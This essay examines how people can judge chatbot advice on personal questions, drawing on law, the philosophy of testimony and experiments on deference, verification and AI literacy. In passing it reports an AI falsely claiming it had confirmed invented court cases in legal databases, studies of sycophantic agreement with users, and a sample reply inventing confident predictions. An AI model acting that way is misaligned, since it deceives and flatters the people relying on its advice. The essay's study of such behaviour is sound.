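These documents state what the companies intend, which may differ from what their models do. In mid-2026, *LLMs as Oracles* tested several models with the same personal requests and found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave more oracular responses than any other model family. This shows that a company's announcement is not enough to establish how its models answer personal questions in general, but it does not prove that OpenAI abandoned its 2025 promise. The test used the version for software developers instead of the ChatGPT app, included minor requests such as choosing fitness goals, and came before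 the October 2026 rules.

The law does more about disclosure and factual errors than about chatbots' bad judgments. Blanchard and colleagues note that Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to tell users when they are dealing with AI and to make AI-generated content identifiable. But someone can know she is talking to a machine and trust it for that reason. The Act's provision on over-reliance, Article 14, applies to systems classed as high-risk, which would not normally include a general chatbot discussing someone's marriage.

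Companies can still be liable for false information. In the Canadian case *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline argued that its website's chatbot was a separate entity. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for the chatbot's misleading answer, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the site. The ruling gives companies a reason to make sure their chatbots describe company policies accurately. It is much less help to someone who regrets leaving a partner on a chatbot's advice, because there is no official answer to compare the advice with.

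### Three answers to "Should I leave my partner?"

Withholding a verdict can also do harm. An adult who asks a direct question may reasonably want a direct answer, and a chatbot that responds only with questions can seem paternalistic. Some people have no friend to ask, and others are in danger and need to hear that what is happening to them is abuse.

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her partner has twice read her private messages and apologised both times, and that she no longer looks forward to coming home. She asks whether she should leave him. The table gives three possible replies.

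| Approach | Reply |
|---|---|
| Give a verdict | "Yes. He doesn't respect you, and men like this don't change. Leave now and you'll feel like yourself again within six months." |
| Decline to judge | "Only you can answer that. Every relationship is different. You might find it helpful to talk to a therapist." |
| Help her judge | "Reading your messages was a serious breach of your privacy, and his apology after the first time didn't stop him. I can't tell from here whether he would change. Are you ever afraid of him, or does he control whom you see or what you spend? If so, a domestic abuse helpline can help you plan safely, whether or not you decide to leave. If not, what would have to be different in three months for you to want to stay?" |

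The verdict is quick and may be right, but the chatbot has no basis for saying that he won't change or how she will feel in six months. If she believes these claims, she may leave because of a prediction the chatbot invented.

The refusal contains nothing false, so it would pass a test that counted only errors. But the chatbot doesn't address what she wrote, ask whether she is safe, or give her a better way to think about the decision.

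The last reply best answers the charge of paternalism, because the chatbot leaves out only what it can't know. It calls the breach of privacy serious, addresses the possibility of danger and lets her decide how much the rest of the relationship is worth. The reply still influences her, as any choice of facts and questions would. It is also longer and takes more effort from her, which may be why some people would rate it lower than the verdict.

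The 52 people who donated their chat histories for *LLMs as Oracles* also said how they wanted AI to answer personal questions. Six leaned towards being told what to do, 22 leaned towards help in reaching their own conclusion, and 24 wanted an equal balance. So a chatbot that never offered an opinion would disappoint many of them.

If the woman still wants an opinion, the chatbot can give one she can argue with: "From what you've told me, I'd lean towards leaving, mainly because he did it again after apologising. I'd be less sure if he has since agreed to get help, or if the relationship has good sides you haven't mentioned."

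## What users can do to judge a chatbot's answer

Users can't see how a chatbot produced an answer, but they can consider what it could be based on and check it against other information. Experiments support some of these methods, while only arguments support the others. Knowing how chatbots work seems to help less than one might expect.

### Taking someone's word for it

Much of what people know comes from what others have told them. Nadia believes she was born in a particular town because her parents told her. Philosophers call this testimony, and they have long disagreed about when it justifies a belief. David Hume thought that trust in testimony must rest on experience of how often such reports turn out to be true. Thomas Reid, his contemporary, thought that people may believe others unless they have a reason for doubt.

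Reid's view would let Nadia believe a chatbot without evidence that it is reliable, but only if a chatbot counts as a speaker. Magnus doubts that it does. When a student tells him she is from Vermont, he assumes that she knows where she is from and is being sincere. He argues that a chatbot has no beliefs in the usual sense, so he can't assume that it knows what it is talking about or that it is sincere.

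Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, describes the standard view that testimony must come from someone who intends to inform, is responsible for the truth of the statement and can be trusted as a person is. He agrees that chatbots don't qualify, but he also thinks they differ from instruments such as a fuel gauge. The fuel in the tank moves the gauge's needle and the driver only has to read it, whereas a chatbot produces sentences whose content people need to assess. Freiman therefore proposes a third category, "technology-based beliefs", though naming the category does not settle when such beliefs are justified.

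Freiman also discusses the opposing view of the philosopher Green, who thinks machines can testify. On this view, a belief someone gets from a machine can have the same content as one they get from a person, feel the same and draw on the same abilities in the listener. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, call chatbots "proto-assertors", which fall between things that make assertions and things that don't.

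The dispute matters in practice because people may trust a chatbot by default, as they trust a speaker. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) argues that people ordinarily do, and that first-person language and built-in corrections encourage it. It relies partly on readers' own experience as evidence. If it is right, Nadia has to make a deliberate effort to treat a reply as something to check.

### Track record, independence and accountability

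According to the philosopher Ernest Sosa, whose account Freiman summarises, each correct reading from an instrument gives a person more reason to rely on the next. This works well for a thermometer, which does only one thing.

A chatbot answers questions of every kind, and its accuracy on one kind may be weak evidence of its accuracy on another. In 2023 Magnus asked ChatGPT about inductive risk, a much-discussed topic in philosophy, and its answers could be pretty good. He then asked about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, a name that appears in only a handful of papers, and often got terrible answers. One reply attributed the thesis to William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. Current chatbots make fewer mistakes like this, but his point still holds. Even if a chatbot has given Nadia correct train times for a year, she can't infer from this that it understands her boss.

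Independent support can expose an error that the original source would repeat. Magnus recalls two lawyers who cited court cases that ChatGPT had invented. Like Allan Brooks, one of them had asked the chatbot to check its own answer. When he asked whether the cases were real, ChatGPT replied that it had confirmed them in legal databases, which it had no way of doing.

Accountability gives an adviser a reason to be careful and gives the person who took the advice someone to complain to. Bertina and Shakeri argue that nobody is clearly answerable for a chatbot's advice, because responsibility is spread across designers, service providers, regulators and users. The Air Canada ruling shows, however, that a company can be held responsible for its chatbot. Accountability is also no substitute for accuracy, and a source can be accurate without being accountable, as a thermometer is. Accountability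 matters most when users have no good way to check the chatbot's track record, as with advice about a marriage.

### Deferring on facts and on values

Suppose an AI system is right about a certain kind of medical scan 95% of the time and Nadia is right 70% of the time. If she overrules it whenever they disagree, she will still be right only 70% of the time. Some philosophers conclude that people should replace their own reasons with the verdict of a source that reliably does better.

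Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, thinks this goes too far, because even a very accurate system may lack something the user knows. He would have people treat its output as a strong reason to weigh with their others, and hold back from deferring if:

- the question falls outside the area where testers have validated the system;
- the system shows bias or keeps making errors;
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees;
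- the user has evidence that the system probably did not consider.

A chatbot's claim about what Nadia's boss intends fails the first condition and probably the last. Its claim about her notice period may meet all four, though she can also look that up.

Taking an answer on trust raises a further problem when the question is about values. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, point out that it isn't odd to believe a physicist who says that matter has more than four phases, but it does seem odd to believe that eating meat is wrong *solely* because a friend says so. A person who believes it for that reason has a conclusion without understanding it, and may not know what to do in a slightly different case.

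Users can instead judge a chatbot's reasons for themselves. A man whose friend reminds him that he only wants a bicycle for a flat, paved commute can see that an expensive mountain bike is a bad choice without trusting the friend's taste in bikes. Similarly, a chatbot's answer might include the point that a colleague would have to cancel a holiday if Nadia left now. She should first check that this is true, and can then decide how much it matters.

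Landes and colleagues tested whether people use AI advice this way. In one of their dilemmas, someone has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds a buyer who will pay $300. The 663 participants in their third study gave their opinion before and after reading a chatbot's advice to choose the selfish option. Advice without reasons, lengthened by restating the dilemma, moved people about 7 points towards that option on a 100-point scale. Advice with sensible reasons moved them about 10 points, according to a rough calculation from the published averages, but the difference was not statistically significant. Advice with absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and might feel undervalued, moved people about 7 points away from the selfish option.

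The researchers conclude that people defer to advice as long as it seems good enough. The earlier finding that people reject badly justified advice is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, because advice with no justification still swayed people. Another possible explanation is that the case for an extra $100 is obvious, so stating it may have added little, and the restatement of the dilemma may have reminded people of it.

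A chatbot's track record also made no detectable difference to how much its advice changed people's opinions. In the second study, some of the 490 participants first got useless advice from the chatbot on other problems. When one of them complained about lazy teammates, it recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plants. People trusted this chatbot less, but its later advice about the dilemma changed their opinions about as much as the same advice from a sensible chatbot.

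Nadia could guard against this by ignoring the recommendation and judging the reasons as if a stranger had given them. If they would not persuade her, she should not accept the recommendation.

### Checks and the evidence for them

Nadia can ask whether a record could settle her question, whether it depends on her values, or whether it concerns the future or someone's private thoughts. The argument for this check is that fluency can't supply information the chatbot doesn't have. Asking what kind of question it is differs from guessing how hard it is for a chatbot, which people do badly. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who thought a question was hard for the chatbot did better when its answer was wrong but worse when it was right.

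**Users can look for an outside source.** Studies of this approach have had mixed results. Sam Wineburg and colleagues reported in 2022 that high school students became better at judging websites after six lessons on leaving a page to see what other sources say about it. But Yazan and colleagues found that people who opened more non-AI websites were no more likely to answer correctly, even when the chatbot was wrong. People who used other AI tools were more accurate overall, but not significantly more accurate when the chatbot was wrong. Yazan and colleagues also cite five experiments in which searching online made people 18% to 22% more likely to rate false or misleading articles as true.

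The type of source probably explains part of this. The questions in that experiment resembled the one about the India fund, so a quick search could easily turn up the same mistake. Nadia should check her notice period in the law or an official guide to it instead of counting how many websites agree with the chatbot.

**Users can ask a question without revealing the answer they hope for.** In a 2023 study of sycophancy led by Anthropic researchers, chatbots commented more favourably on an argument when users said they liked it, and less favourably when users said they disliked it. This supports asking "What are the effects of leaving in the middle of a project?" instead of "It wouldn't be selfish to leave, would it?" The study did not test whether people make better decisions when they leave out such cues.

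**Users can put the other side's case in a new chat.** Nadia could write as her boss, describing an employee who wants to leave halfway through a project. She needs a new chat, with any memory feature turned off, because earlier messages can influence the reply. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng et al., 2025) tested language models on both sides of moral conflicts. In 48% of cases, the models told each side that it was not in the wrong. If that happens to Nadia, the first verdict tells her little about who is right. If the chatbot sides with the same person both times, she can be only mildly reassured, because she wrote both accounts.

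Writing the boss's case may also help Nadia herself. In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston found that people judged evidence about the death penalty with less bias when told to consider how they would have judged it if it had supported the other side. Just telling people to be fair did not have this effect.

Users can **ask for the base rate**, which is how often something has happened in comparable past cases. This has good support from forecasting research. In tournaments run by Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and colleagues, some volunteers received less than an hour of training, which included how to find comparable past cases. They forecast world events about 6% to 11% more accurately than untrained volunteers, though the result may not carry over fully to people asking chatbots about their own lives.

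Users can write down a chatbot's predictions before the outcome is known, so that they don't have to rely on memory. In a study published in 1975, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union. Afterwards, people tended to remember giving higher chances than they actually had to events they thought had happened. A useful record includes the chatbot's exact words, a deadline and a probability. A prediction too vague to record this way is hard to check. Users would still need many predictions to judge the chatbot's calibration.

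### "Will my business survive its first two years?"

Suppose Nadia wants to leave her job and open a café in the United States. She tells a chatbot her plan, and it replies, "Yes. With your passion and that location, you'll be thriving in two years."

"Thriving" is vague, so she needs a clearer question, such as whether the café will still be open, with at least one employee, two years after it first hires someone. She can then look for a base rate. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, 68.9% of US private-sector establishments that started in March 2013 were still operating two years later. In accommodation and food services, the figure was 72.5%.

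The survival rate depends on which businesses are counted. QualityInfo's *The Age of Oregon's Private Business Establishments* explains that an establishment is usually a single location, and that its age is measured from the first quarter in which it has employees. The 72.5% can therefore include new branches of large companies, which may have more money behind them than Nadia does. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *New business establishments* (2005) covered only new firms with one location. It found a two-year survival rate of 65% in leisure and hospitality, and noted that this was only slightly below average, despite the popular belief that restaurants constantly fail. A chatbot could easily repeat that belief, so Nadia should open the source of any figure it gives her.

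The age of the data matters less than the location of the business. Axios (2025) reports a five-year survival rate of 51.6% for businesses that opened in the year ending March 2019, close to the 50.6% for those that started in March 2013. The five-year rate was 57.6% in West Virginia but 41.1% in Washington state.

About 70% is a reasonable starting point, which is odds of 7 to 3. Nadia has never run a café, and her savings would cover only four months of losses. Nobody has given her a figure for how much this matters. But suppose she thinks such a weak start is somewhere between equally common and twice as common among cafés that close as among those that survive. In the worse case, her odds fall by half:

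7/3 × 1/2 = 7/6, or a probability of 7/13 ≈ 54%

Her adjusted range is therefore about 54% to 70%. The base rate comes from data, but the adjustment is her own judgment, and the same range from a chatbot would also depend on judgment. The table lists facts that should move her estimate up or down. Those directions are based on common sense, not survey findings.

| What Nadia could find out | Would raise her estimate | Would lower it |
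|---|---|---|
| Sales at a trial stall | Regular customers and a profit | Losses on most days |
| Money | A loan covering another eight months | An expensive repair before opening |
| Help | An experienced manager agrees to join | Her business partner pulls out |
| Rent | Fixed for two years | A large increase after one year |
| Competition | The nearest café closes | A chain opens next door |
| Other options | No better job in sight | Her old employer offers more money |

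The last row is a reminder that a café can close without having failed, for example if Nadia leaves it for a better job. It can also survive while paying her less than she earns now. If she mainly wants to know whether to open it, she needs to estimate her income and decide how much risk she can bear, and she can't get either answer from a survival rate.

A confident answer may come true even if the chatbot gives the same answer to everyone. A chatbot that told every new café owner they would succeed would be right about survival roughly 70% of the time, and the owners whose cafés survived might well remember it as a good adviser.

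### Does knowing about AI help?

People who know less about AI may be keener to use it. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025), Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel found this pattern across countries and in several studies of individuals. People with less knowledge were more likely to see AI as magical, especially when it did things that seem to require human qualities. This, rather than a higher opinion of AI's abilities, explained the pattern. It could apply to a chatbot that discusses Nadia's marriage, but people who want to use AI don't necessarily believe its answers.

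Yazan and colleagues measured something closer to over-trust. When the chatbot was wrong, people whose chatbot literacy was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of answering correctly. When it was right, literacy made no significant difference. This pattern is desirable, but more literate people were not significantly more likely to check other sources. Participants also rated their own literacy, and frequent chatbot users rated themselves higher.

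Other results suggest that AI literacy doesn't always help. In the experiment on predicted choices, people with higher self-rated AI literacy were more likely to give up the guaranteed dollar. In *AI Makes You Smarter But None the Wiser* (2025), Daniela Fernandes and colleagues had people solve logic problems with ChatGPT. Participants overestimated how well they had done, and those with higher AI literacy judged their performance less accurately.

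Trials of teaching give better evidence about cause and effect. In 2025 Brett Puppart and Jaan Aru randomly assigned high school seniors either to a control group or to read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it. The students then solved maths puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. They accepted 52.1% of the wrong suggestions. Reading the text did not significantly reduce this, but it did make students ignore more of the correct suggestions.

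In 2022 Chun-Wei Chiang and Ming Yin tested short tutorials for people using a machine learning model to make decisions. People who were already good at the task became less likely to over-rely on the model in cases unlike its training data, but the tutorials didn't change how much people who were bad at the task relied on it. A longer course with practice and feedback might do better.

General knowledge of AI may not be enough to judge a chatbot's answer because, like a disclaimer under every answer, it doesn't show which answers are wrong. Users need to know the subject to spot an error, and feeling familiar with a subject is a poor guide to how well they know it. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who felt more familiar with a topic were more likely to accept the chatbot's wrong answers about it.

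### Whose job is it to check?

Only users can do some parts of judging an answer. Nadia knows what she left out of her account, what she could bear to lose and how much she values loyalty. She also has to live with the decision, so it seems reasonable that she bears some responsibility for it.

But Nadia can't check everything. Yazan and colleagues cite a finding that 88% of the utterances in information-seeking conversations contain claims worth checking. If she asks 20 questions a day and spends five minutes checking each answer, that takes an hour and 40 minutes. People in a crisis, who may have the most to lose from bad advice, are also likely to have the least time and energy to check it.

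Companies can test a chatbot on thousands of questions and correct a fault for everyone at once. They also chose the conversational design that, according to *The Inconsistency Critique*, encourages people to treat replies as if a person were vouching for them. Telling users to verify everything can make them responsible for the problems this design causes. Bertina and Shakeri argue, however, that focusing only on developers' liability overlooks the way lonely people come to depend on these systems for advice.

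Magnus compares the problem with early worries about Wikipedia. Readers got used to Wikipedia, but the site also changed its policies to make false information harder to add.
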